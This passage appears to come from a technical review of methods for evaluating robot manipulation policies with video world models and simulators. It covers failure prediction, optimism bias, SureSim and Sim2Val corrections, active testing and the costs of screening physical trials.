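The team next tested five checkpoints under four kinds of change to the scene: a red, green or blue cloth as a background, a small soft toy (about 8 to 10 cm), a large one (about 25 to 30 cm), and an unfamiliar object to handle, such as a pink kitchen brush. An image editor made each change in the overhead view only. A separately trained version of Veo generated the other three views to match, and the policy ran from these images. RoboART, by comparison, edits the starting images but never runs the policy. To check the predictions, the team recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could.

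For the checkpoint that had performed best in ordinary conditions, the world model predicted that toys of either size would reduce the success rate least, a new background would reduce it more, and an unfamiliar object would reduce it most. The real trials supported this order, with a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06 and a Pearson correlation of 0.86. The predicted success rates were again too low.

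These two figures are based on only four kinds of change. Two unrelated sets of four normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of 0.86 or higher about 7% of the time. If the MMRV came from a single tied or misordered pair, that pair's real success rates differed by 12 points. The result is encouraging, but a tester with fifty conditions would need more evidence before trusting the ranking.

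The world model also predicted which checkpoints would perform best under each change, especially for backgrounds and distractors. Every checkpoint had a low success rate with unfamiliar objects, so there was little difference between them to predict.

A generated run can suggest why a policy fails, which a predicted success rate alone cannot. Many of the best checkpoint's failures with unfamiliar objects came from reaching for the wrong object. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, an object from its training data. An engineer who sees this would collect demonstrations with more varied objects and instructions rather than work on the grasp itself.

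### Searching for unsafe behaviour

The same system can put a policy in scenes that would be dangerous to stage. The DeepMind team generated pairs of an image and a user's request, then had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro filter them. A pair stayed in the set only if it met three conditions:

- The scene contained a hazard, such as a sharp knife, a hot object or a full glass.
- Judging what was safe required both the image and the request.
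- The request or the scene was ambiguous. "Pick up the bottle" might refer to several bottles, one of them unsafe, or "put it on the counter" might allow a spot too close to the edge. Other scenes required a particular grip or path, or had a person within reach.

The team left out requests that are plainly unsafe, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device. A separate filter can reject those without any information about the policy. But a request for a block that lies beside somebody's hand is reasonable, and the danger depends on how the robot moves, so the tester has to run the policy.

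In one generated run, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, the policy closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved unsafely in the same ways.

These examples show that the method can find real hazards. The report does not give the share of predicted hazards that were false alarms, or the share of real hazards that the world model missed. Eight-second runs would miss anything that goes wrong later.

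*WAtcher* (2026) reports a similar count, though for a safeguard used during real runs rather than for a test environment. A robot arm worked in 60 layouts with a staged hazard, such as a cup near the edge of a table, and 60 without one. Hazardous events occurred in 43 of the 60 staged-hazard layouts when the safeguard was off and in 6 when it was on. The safeguard raised false alarms in 3 of the 60 harmless layouts. Even with this many layouts, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 4% to 21% for hazardous events with the safeguard on and 1% to 14% for false alarms.

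### What goes wrong in generated video

The DeepMind team reports that objects sometimes appear from nowhere in the generated video, in one example while the gripper is handling a different object. The model is particularly weak at simulating contact with small objects, and the team expects more varied recordings of contact to help. The team also says that keeping views consistent over runs of a minute or more is an unsolved problem.

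Other systems also have trouble with contact. In *RoboWorld*, scenes are usually stable until the robot touches an object, which may then fall apart or change shape. Ma, Su and colleagues asked people to mark the first obvious error in each generated run. On average, this error came 83% of the way through in cube sorting but 43% of the way through in block stacking, where a slight misplacement can topple the tower.

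Cameras cannot directly record how hard a gripper presses, so adding touch to the world model may help. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a world model of both vision and touch. Training it with extra information about the state of the scene raised its average correlation with real success from 0.602 to 0.885 over four tasks, with the largest gains on handling a test tube and blocks.

Common measures of video quality do not reliably detect these errors. Ma, Wang and colleagues compared automatic measures with scores from people, who rated generated runs from 0 to 3 based on whether the outcome matched the real robot's and whether the video was physically believable. Consistency of the main subject correlated with people's scores at 0.88, but consistency of the background correlated at −0.45. A video in which nothing moves would have a perfectly consistent background, even though it is useless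 for testing a policy.

### The systems of 2026

Four systems published between March and July 2026 address different parts of the problem. The table gives the results that matter most to a tester.

| System | Main improvement | Speed and run length | Scoring | Agreement with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive World Simulator (March) | Fast, stable video on one consumer graphics card | 15 images a second, stable for over 10 minutes | Progress on each task | Strong correlation on four tasks, with scores slightly too high on three |
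| PiL-World (June) | Closer match to real outcomes, including failures | Up to five rounds of 45 control steps | Three people | Average gap of 12 points, correlation of 0.94 |
| RoboWorld (July) | Fast long runs with automatic scoring | 15.3 images a second, 30-second runs | GPT-4o, from 0 to 5 | Correlation of 0.989 over eight policies |
| GigaWorld-1 (July) | Following actions over long runs | Video quality checked over 40 seconds | People or a trained model, from 0 to 3 | 14.9% better than strong earlier models on its main measure of agreement |

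The agreement figures come from different robots, tasks and policies, so they do not rank the systems.

Interactive World Simulator is the easiest of these for a small laboratory to use. For each task, Wang, Syed and colleagues recorded about 600 episodes of a robot playing with the objects, which took one person about six hours. Training took about another 18 hours on one data-centre graphics card. They tested four kinds of policy, at several checkpoints, from 20 starting scenes per task. The tasks included threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces, both of which are hard to reproduce in a physics simulator. The images are only 128 pixels square. All the starting scenes resembled the model's training data, so the results do not show whether the simulator can predict the effect of a new lamp or a different table height.

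*RoboWorld* covers far more scenes. Jeon and colleagues ran eight policies starting from the first images of trials in RoboArena, the shared test in which volunteers compare policies at many sites. They generated 4,186 videos in about 100 hours on a data-centre graphics card, or 86 seconds per run. At an assumed $3 an hour, each run would cost about 7 cents plus scoring, compared with $1.20 for 2.4 minutes of a person's time.

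The scoring scale in *RoboWorld* separates errors by the policy from errors in the video. If an object vanishes after the robot has picked it up correctly, the policy still gets partial credit. With this scale, the rank correlation with RoboArena was 0.970, compared with 0.922 when GPT-4o judged only success or failure. GPT-4o looks for errors in the wrist view but judges progress from the two fixed cameras. When it also used the wrist view to judge success, the correlation fell to 0.862.

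GPT-4o scored the runs too leniently. In about 100 runs that people also scored, its average was roughly one point higher than theirs on the five-point scale, and it sometimes reported success when the scene had hardly changed. Lenient scoring of failed runs inflates the scores of weak policies most, because they fail more often.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a mine tunnel, an operating room and a spacecraft. Scores in these edited scenes had a correlation of 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena ranking. The predicted ranking therefore barely changed, but nobody ran the robots in those places to check whether it was right. If the policies would really rank differently in a mine tunnel, a high correlation with the ordinary ranking would mean the prediction was wrong.

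*GigaWorld-1* both introduces a new system and studies what makes a world model useful. It draws on 324,000 generated segments, usually 20 to 30 per run, from more than 100 teams in a public competition. A model with 5 billion parameters scored higher than one with 22 billion on a set of automatic measures, so size alone did not decide quality. The best of the existing models had been trained on robotics and driving video.

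Ma, Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language model to replace human scorers. It gave the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one level for 99.2%. But a one-level difference can be a disagreement about whether the generated outcome matched the real one, since a score of 2 means that it did and a score of 1 means that it did not.

### Do models trained on successes predict too much success?

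Most robot recordings show people completing tasks. A model trained on them may learn that a carton rises after a gripper approaches it, whatever the gripper does next. Researchers call this tendency optimism bias. In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), the instruction said that the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean lift.

Generated video can also turn real successes into failures, for example when an object vanishes. As with errors by AutoEval's success classifier, the overall effect depends on the real success rate. The predicted success rate tends to be too high when most real runs fail, but it can be too low when most succeed, because even a model that tends to overpredict success then has few failures to turn into successes.

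The *PiL-World* results show how large the errors can be when most real runs succeed. Ma, Su and colleagues compared their system with Ctrl-World, an earlier world model, using the same policy on three tasks.

| Task | Real success | PiL-World | Ctrl-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

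Ctrl-World's predictions were far too low, probably because errors appeared early in its video. The first obvious error came 42% of the way through a run on average, compared with 70% for PiL-World. PiL-World was trained on failed runs as well as successful ones, but it also differed from Ctrl-World in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on failed runs.

In *GroundedDream* (2026), which used a simulator in place of a real robot, Ctrl-World instead overestimated success, especially for weak checkpoints, making the checkpoints look more alike than they were. *DreamTrue* (2026), which also used a simulator for comparison, reports a similar pattern in its baseline model, which showed failed grasps as completed tasks. Training on alternative actions and their outcomes cut the average error in estimated success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

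*ProWorld* (2026) measures the effect of failure data against real robots, over 12 combinations of policy and task. The lines fitted to its results, in percentage points, were

without failure data: predicted = 0.76 × real + 18.4

with failure data: predicted = 0.82 × real + 10.5

A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would therefore get a prediction of 26% without failure data and 19% with it. At a real rate of 90%, the predictions are 87% and 84%. A tester looking for weak conditions would see a real fall from 90% to 10% as a fall of 61 points without failure data and 66 points with it. The correlation rises only slightly, from 0.93 to 0.95.

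Failed runs are most useful when they show what a different action would have done in the same scene. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took successful demonstrations and changed the actions partway through, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too soon. They ran each altered sequence to see whether it failed, then trained existing world models on the results.

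They tested this on a real arm moving a cup, checking whether the model's generated result of a failing action looked more like a recorded success or a recorded failure. After extra training on successes alone, the model generated images closer to success for 27 of 30 failing actions. When the training also included the altered demonstrations, it did so for 10 of 30. In simulation, with equal numbers of failures, the altered demonstrations also taught the model to separate good actions from bad ones much better than a policy's ordinary failures did.

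Making a model more pessimistic is not enough to make it distinguish success from failure. On one set of long simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' model hardly separated the two. It rated only 2.5% of failing sequences as likely successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successful sequences as failures.

### Whether world models find the conditions that matter

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models could predict a sharp drop in a policy's success rate as an object's position, angle or size changed in small steps. This ability matters most when searching for conditions where a policy is weak. The reference was a physics simulator, so the results measure agreement with the simulator and not with a real robot.

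The world models underestimated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. Each success rate came from only ten generated runs, but chance would not produce such a one-sided result. The models also often misidentified which of two neighbouring conditions was harder. The best model for each kind of change was right in 69% of cases for position, 59% for angle and 76% for size. Repeating the simulator runs gave the same answer at least 95% of the time.

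The predicted reasons for failure were often wrong too. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of the simulator's runs and while placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on it would have collected demonstrations of placing instead of the grasping demonstrations the policy needed. The world model that best predicted overall success rates (correlation 0.597) barely predicted the stages at which different policies failed (correlation 0.052).

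A world model whose results closely match real trials for one set of policies may not match them for another. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a world model tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or benefits from a fault in the generated video.

A tester cannot correct the underestimated drops by multiplying them all by the same factor, because some predictions have the wrong sign. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success rate in the simulator from 100% to zero. Two of the seven world models predicted a drop of 20 percentage points, one predicted no change, and four predicted that the policy would do better.

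## Choosing the physical trials that remain and combining them with simulation

Simulators and world models often get a policy's success rate wrong, but a tester can measure the error by running some of the same scenes on the real robot. The tester can then use that error to correct the average from a much larger set of simulated runs. The tester must also decide which conditions to test physically, and whether checking the simulator takes more physical trials than it saves.

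### Correcting a simulator with paired trials

In a paired trial, the same policy runs from the same starting scene in simulation and on the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, built a method called SureSim on such pairs. In its simplest form, the tester runs n paired trials and N further trials in simulation only, then calculates

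estimate = (1/N) Σ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − Sᵢ)

where Sⱼ is the score of simulation-only trial j, and Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the real and simulated scores in paired trial i. The first term is the simulated average. The second is the average difference between real and simulated scores, which the team calls the rectifier. In one of their experiments, the simulation-only trials averaged 0.174, while the paired trials averaged 0.246 on the real robot and 0.188 in simulation. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.174 + 0.058 = 0.232.

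The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few trustworthy measurements. Astronomers, for example, can let a computer vision model classify a large set of galaxies and use a small number of human labels to correct the total. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the predictions are poor, but poor predictions make it less precise. Its variance is

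Var(R − S)/n + Var(S)/N

compared with Var(R)/n for n physical trials alone. Simulated runs are cheap, so the tester can make N large enough for the second term to almost vanish. Simulation then helps only if the differences R − S vary less than the real scores do.

A simulator can greatly underestimate success rates and still help, because lowering every score by the same amount does not change how much the scores vary. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates in a reconstructed scene were 7 to 14 percentage points below the real ones for nearly every policy and task. Paired trials can correct an offset like that, but errors that differ unpredictably from scene to scene make the estimate less precise.

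SureSim's intervals are valid for any number of paired trials, provided that the scores have fixed limits, such as 0 and 1. The tester must also draw all the scenes independently and at random from the range of scenes they want to know about, and choose at random which of them to run on the real robot.

Drawing all the scenes from the same range is hard in practice. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. For the simulation-only runs, they used more than 2,100 other models from an existing library. In one experiment, the real objects averaged 0.825 on the robot and 0.820 in simulation, but the library objects averaged only 0.772. The corrected estimate was about 0.78, nearly five points below the real average. These figures are averages over 100 random selections of objects, so chance probably explains little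 of the gap. The library objects were probably a little harder, in which case the corrected estimate describes a slightly different set of objects from those tested on the robot.

### What SureSim saved

The team tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm. One was a diffusion policy trained on 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, which they tried on many other objects. The other was π0, a vision-language-action model, fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations for each of seven objects. The team gave real runs partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp. For each policy, they compared SureSim's 90% confidence intervals with those based on physical evaluations alone, using 60 paired evaluations.

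| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Correlation between paired real and simulated scores | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real minus simulated scores | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Physical evaluations saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

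For the diffusion policy, simulation narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Physical evaluations alone would have needed about 80 objects instead of 60 to do the same. Each evaluation of this policy averaged five runs with one object, so simulation saved roughly 100 of 400 physical runs.

The variances in the table suggest larger savings, of up to 48% for the diffusion policy and 35% for π0 with four starting positions. SureSim saves less, probably because its intervals have to be wider to remain valid with few trials and any distribution of scores.

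The last column shows results for the same robot, simulator and policy as the column before it, but without the hardest starting position. π0 then succeeded almost every time, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining differences in its scores, so using simulation no longer saved any physical trials.

### Why a good ranking may save few trials

The number of physical trials that simulation can replace depends on trial-level correlation, which measures how well the simulator or world model predicts the outcome of one policy in each particular scene. Many simulators and world models have correlations above 0.9 with real robots, but those correlations usually compare the average scores of several policies, so they don't show that most physical trials can be replaced.

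Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 50% and 80% of trials, both in simulation and on the real robot. The correlation between their average simulated and real scores is 1. Yet the 50% policy might succeed in one half of the scenes in simulation and in an unrelated half on the robot. For that policy the trial-level correlation is zero, so the simulated result for a scene doesn't help predict the real one.

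Averaging over many trials hides this kind of disagreement. Jeon and colleagues calculated their correlation of 0.989 from the average scores of eight policies, and it rose as they averaged over more trials. *Physical AI* notes that the correlations for another world model, WorldEval, come from four policies per task. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) calculates its correlation from seven pairs of averages, although each average covers 300 paired trials. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation* (2025), the correlation became stable once the researchers ran each policy from 200 simulated starting states. These correlations are useful evidence for choosing between policies, but they do not show how many physical trials a simulator could save when measuring one policy.

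Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derived the possible saving. They multiply the simulated scores by a weight β before making the correction:

estimate = (1/n) Σ (Rᵢ − βSᵢ) + (1/N) Σ βSⱼ

With the best choice of β, the variance is

(Var(R)/n) · [1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)]

where ρ is the trial-level correlation. As N grows, the fraction N/(N + n) approaches 1, and the share of physical trials saved approaches ρ².

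| Trial-level correlation | Largest saving | Trials needed in place of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 19 |

The choice of weight β matters when the correlation is moderate. SureSim subtracts the full simulated score, which means β = 1. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the real scores, so at a correlation of 0.5 this saves no trials, while the best weight would save 25%. SureSim did save trials with π0 at a correlation of 0.59, because the policy's simulated scores varied less than its real ones.

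If a policy succeeds half the time in both simulation and reality, a correlation of 0.5 between the two outcomes means that they agree in 75% of scenes. Agreement is a misleading measure for a more reliable policy. If the policy succeeds in 95% of trials in both settings, the outcomes will agree in about 90% of scenes even if their correlation is zero.

Even a perfect simulator cannot predict every trial if the policy behaves partly at random. Suppose a policy has an 80% chance of success in half of the scenes and a 20% chance in the other half. If a simulator predicted these chances exactly, its predictions would have a correlation of 0.6 with the results of individual physical trials, so it could save at most 36% of those trials. If the tester made only one simulated run per scene, the randomness of that run would reduce the correlation to 0.36 and the saving to 13%. Badithela and colleagues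 therefore averaged 20 simulated runs, from slightly different positions, for each real starting position.

The trial-level correlation is uncertain. If 20 paired trials give a correlation of 0.5, its 95% interval is roughly 0.07 to 0.77, so the savings could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 60%. If 60 pairs give the same correlation, the interval is about 0.28 to 0.67, and the savings could be 8% to 45%.

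### Results from cars and a walking robot

Luo and colleagues tested a self-driving system using a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives, and measured quantities such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. In individual trials, the simulated and real measurements had correlations above 0.9. At intersections, 138 real recordings paired with simulations gave as precise an estimate of the average distance as 807 real recordings would have given alone. Success at grasping is harder to predict, because a few millimetres can decide the outcome.

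In a test on a four-legged robot, the correlation between real and simulated errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and adding simulation to 200 real trials reduced the variance of the estimate by just 0.3%. A small model, trained on 50 of the paired trials to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, raised the correlation to 0.62. That was enough for 145 paired trials to match the precision of 200 real trials without simulation. The 50 training trials bring the total to 195, so the first test saves only five real trials. Later tests save more if they can reuse the trained model.

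Badithela and colleagues also found that *Sim2Val*'s intervals can be too narrow when there are few paired trials. In some tests on artificial data, they contained the known average less often than they should have. SureSim's intervals did not have this problem, which matters if the result will support a safety claim.

Other methods do not need paired scenes. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) starts with many simulators that predict different averages and amounts of variation. Before each physical trial, the program uses their predictions to place imaginary bets against every possible value of the true average. It rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting stake by 20, and the remaining values form the interval. Only real outcomes decide the bets, so bad simulators make the interval wider but not invalid. The tester may stop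 at any time. With at most 30 trials, the intervals were on average 32% narrower than those of nine other methods, but with at most ten trials they were only 10% narrower. Some of those nine methods are very cautious, so these averages do not show how many trials a tester would save over the best ordinary interval.

*X4Val* (2026) trains its predictor partly on unpaired data from other settings, but the scenes in the final calculation must still come from the conditions the robot will work in.

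### Letting each result choose the next trial

SureSim estimates average performance over a range of scenes. To find where a policy fails, a tester needs an estimate for each condition. Active testing aims to produce these estimates with fewer trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, runs a trial in the condition that should improve the model most, updates the model and repeats.

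Liao and colleagues tested this approach on the 2,331 physical trials from their full grid, which covered three tasks and three factors. They limited the program to 100 trials per task. The first 30 were random, and the program then used the results so far to choose the condition for each remaining trial.

One of their models, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions produce similar scores. It measures the similarity of conditions x and x′ as

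k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ²)

where xᵢ is the value of factor i, σ² sets the overall variation in scores, and ℓᵢ sets how far a factor must change before the scores become unrelated. The program learns these values from the trials. If table height matters little, its ℓ becomes large, and a result at one height also informs predictions at the others.

The most effective combination instead used four small neural networks, trained on the same results but from different random starting values. The program searched for conditions where each network predicted a narrow range of scores but the ranges differed, because a physical trial there can show which predictions are wrong. Where the outcome is random, all four networks predict a wide range of scores, and another trial would do little to improve their predictions.

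Active testing typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. Its results also varied less between campaigns, which is useful because a tester normally runs only one. But Liao and colleagues replayed stored results instead of running new trials. They had only one result for each condition, so they assumed that the policy would behave the same way if a trial were repeated. They also chose the best combination after comparing several on the same three tasks, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks.

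Trials chosen this way cannot be used directly in SureSim's formula. If the program favours scenes in which the simulator overestimates the policy's performance, the average correction will make the final estimate too low. One remedy is to give every scene a known chance of selection and divide its correction by that chance, so that the correction from a scene with a one-in-ten chance is multiplied by ten. Badithela and colleagues leave active selection to future work.

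The physical failures are also useful for training. Liao and colleagues collected new demonstrations either in conditions where they had seen the policy fail or in conditions where their model predicted failure with high confidence. On the task of setting a cup upright, training on the first set raised the average score by 0.61 points out of 3, and training on the second raised it by 0.45.

### The cost of changing conditions

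The number of trials doesn't include the work of changing the setup between them. Moving a block takes seconds, but changing the table height or remounting a camera can take minutes. A tester who picks 100 random conditions in advance can sort them so that each change happens only once. Active testing doesn't allow this sorting, because the program chooses each condition only after it has the previous result.

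Suppose that each trial takes one minute and each change of table height or camera viewpoint takes five. Three heights and three viewpoints make nine arrangements. A random test of 100 trials, sorted by arrangement, takes 145 minutes: 100 for the trials and 45 for setting up the arrangements. An active test that saves 30 trials still begins with 30 random ones, which the tester can sort in the same way. If the next 40 trials switch freely among the nine arrangements, they require about 36 more changes. The active test then takes 70 minutes for trials, 45 for the first nine setups and 180 for the later changes. Its total is 295 minutes, about twice as long as the random test.

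Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, include the cost of switching in the choice. They score each possible trial as

expected information / (λ · switching cost + 1)

where λ sets how much the cost matters. Take λ = 1 and a trial in the current arrangement that offers 0.10 units of information at no switching cost. Another offers 0.25 units but has a switching cost of 2, so its score is 0.083 and the program stays where it is. It also runs three trials each time it selects a task and policy, which spreads the cost of the change.

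The method was tested on stored results from two real-robot studies and a simulator. For the same total cost, choosing trials by expected information often gave better estimates of average performance than choosing at random. On the real-robot data, picking a task and running every policy on it generally had a lower cost than picking a new task and policy each time. The switching costs were assumed, such as 1 for swapping objects and 3 for changing robots, compared with 0.5 for a trial. The program also considers only the next step, so it may skip a high-cost change that would be worthwhile over the following ten trials.

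### One campaign, with and without screening

Screening is a simpler way to save trials. The tester uses edited images or simulation to predict the effect of every condition, then runs most of the physical trials under the conditions that look worst. For example, if a policy has a 65% success rate in ordinary conditions, the tester could predict how much each of twelve changed conditions would lower that rate, then run most of the physical trials under those with the largest predicted drops.

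| | Test everything | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal conditions | 30 | 30 |
| Conditions predicted to be worst | 3 × 20 = 60 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Conditions predicted to be safe | 9 × 20 = 180 | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Total trials | 270 | 110 |
| Labour at 2.4 minutes per trial | 10.8 hours | 4.4 hours |

Screening reduces the number of trials by 160, or 59%, and the tester sets up five changed conditions instead of twelve. The confirming trials also give unbiased success rates, because the tester used the predictor to choose the three conditions before seeing any physical results. With three main comparisons instead of twelve, the tester can apply a less severe correction for multiple tests.

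Screening does less to prevent damage, because the 160 trials it removes are mostly ones predicted to be safe, while the trials most likely to break something remain. With a humanoid, the tester might confirm only the worst condition or stop after the first few failures.

Correcting the remaining results with simulation would save fewer trials than screening does. If the trial-level correlation were 0.5 everywhere, the best weighting would cut the 110 trials by at most 28. With 10 or 20 trials per condition, the tester could not estimate that weighting reliably enough to count on the reduction.

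Suppose the predictor ranks the changed table height as safe, but the policy succeeds there in only 10% of trials. Ten trials at that height would almost certainly expose the problem, since a policy with a 10% success rate has a 99% chance of succeeding three times or fewer. But if the tester spot-checks two of the nine supposedly safe conditions at random, there is a 78% chance that table height is not one of them.

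The tester is more likely to find the weakness by running fewer trials in each of more conditions. The tester could run two trials in each of the nine conditions, then eight more in any condition where both fail. At the bad table height, both trials fail 81% of the time. In a condition where the policy still succeeds 65% of the time, both fail about 12% of the time, so the tester will follow up about one false alarm on average. The campaign takes about 122 trials instead of 110, and the chance of finding the weakness rises from 22% to about 80%. The tester has to set up all nine conditions, so this plan suits easy changes, such as coloured lamps, better than changes that involve rebuilding the bench.

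Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how much a failure costs once the robot is in use. At $1.23 per trial, the original screening plan saves about $197. If the robot later does 1,000 jobs at the bad table height, it will fail about 900 times instead of the expected 350, or 550 more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the predictor misses a weakness like this, and a 78% chance that the spot checks then miss it too. The expected number of extra failures is 0.10 × 0.78 × 550, or about 43, so screening saves money only if each one costs less than about $4.60. A dropped toy might cost less than that, but a broken glass would probably cost more.

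### How many policies a predictor must serve

Before relying on a predictor, a tester has to compare it with real results, and those trials count against the saving. If V is the number of physical trials run only for validation, B the cost of building the predictor, c the cost of a physical trial and s the number of trials saved per policy, then the predictor starts to save when

number of policies > (V + B/c) / s

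In the campaign above, s is 160. The table shows how many policies would have to go through the screening plan before it made up for each of three amounts of validation, leaving out the building cost.

| Validation | Physical trials | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoboART's twelve factors and two policies | more than 500 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's Veo study | more than 1,600 | 11 |
| Full tests of ten policies | 2,700 | 17 |

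The two published studies answered wider research questions, so a laboratory would not have to repeat them in full. The third row is an estimate of the testing needed to show that a predictor rarely misses serious weaknesses. By the rule of three, a predictor must catch all of about 30 serious weaknesses before a tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. If each policy has three serious weaknesses among the twelve conditions, the tester must test ten policies in all twelve conditions to find 30.

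The cost of building a simulation can matter as much as the cost of validating it. Forty hours spent on a simulated scene, at $30 an hour, cost as much as about 980 physical trials with a small arm. When this is added to the cost of 500 validation trials, the simulation must be used to test ten policies to recover its cost. Editing images takes far less preparation than building a simulated scene.

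Validation is much cheaper when the trials also serve another purpose. A laboratory that already tests every policy in all twelve conditions can compare the predictor's output with those results, without running extra physical trials. If the predictions prove accurate, the laboratory can start using the predictor for screening with the next policy. The break-even calculation applies only to trials that the laboratory would not otherwise have run.

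SureSim needs no separate validation, because its paired trials both measure the policy and correct the simulator. It saves money only if the trials it removes would cost more than building the simulated scene. Cutting a 325-trial test by 25% removes about 81 trials. With the small arm, that saves $100 per policy, so a $1,200 simulation would have to be used for 12 policies to recover its cost. With a humanoid, where expected damage is $98 per trial, removing 81 trials would save about $7,900, more than the cost of the simulation, on the first policy.

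### When to validate again

A predictor's errors differ between policies, and they are not always more alike for checkpoints from the same training run. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. They used a physics simulator in place of a real robot and trained a separate world model to predict its results. The model's errors cancelled out best between checkpoints from the same run on the walking task, but slightly better between policies from different runs on the running task.

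The world model ranked the policies well, with rank correlations (Kendall's τ) of 0.96 and 0.80. But when two policies started from the same state, the model's errors for them were almost unrelated, with average correlations of 0.007 and 0.09. The policies soon moved differently, so the model had to predict different events for each. Matching the starting states therefore barely improved the precision of the comparisons.

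Developers have a stronger reason to validate a policy again after training it inside the predictor. Ariq and Ahmad further trained ten policies per task against the fixed world model. Their average scores in the physics simulator fell by 22 points on the running task and 28 on the walking task. The original policies had scored from about 40 to 116 on running and from 24 to 171 on walking. The model's predicted scores did not rise on average, so a developer could not have relied on suspiciously high predictions to detect the problem. A laboratory that trains in simulation should keep a separate simulator for testing, or return to full physical tests.

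For a new checkpoint with the same design and similar training data, the 110-trial campaign can serve as the check, because its confirming trials and spot checks show whether the predicted order still holds. The nominal trials are needed anyway. If a condition predicted to be safe turns out to be bad, the tester should also run the remaining conditions. A policy with a new design or substantially different training data needs a full test of all twelve conditions before screening resumes.

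A new task also needs a full test, since it brings new objects, new kinds of contact and new ways to fail. So does a different robot, gripper or camera position, because each changes the images or how the robot moves. Even removing one of π0's four starting positions lowered the trial-level correlation from 0.59 to −0.05, so a tester who changes the mix of scenes should recalculate the correlation before relying on simulation to save trials.

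A laboratory that has kept its old checkpoints, starting images and real scores can check an updated simulator or image editor without new physical trials. It runs the new version on the stored checkpoints and images and compares the predictions with the real scores. Spot checks add to this record with every campaign. After 15 policies, the tester will have checked 30 conditions that were predicted to be safe. If none of them proved seriously weak, then by the rule of three, fewer than about 10% of such conditions are likely to be seriously weak. That limit holds only if the tester chose the spot checks at random and the later policies and conditions resemble the earlier ones.
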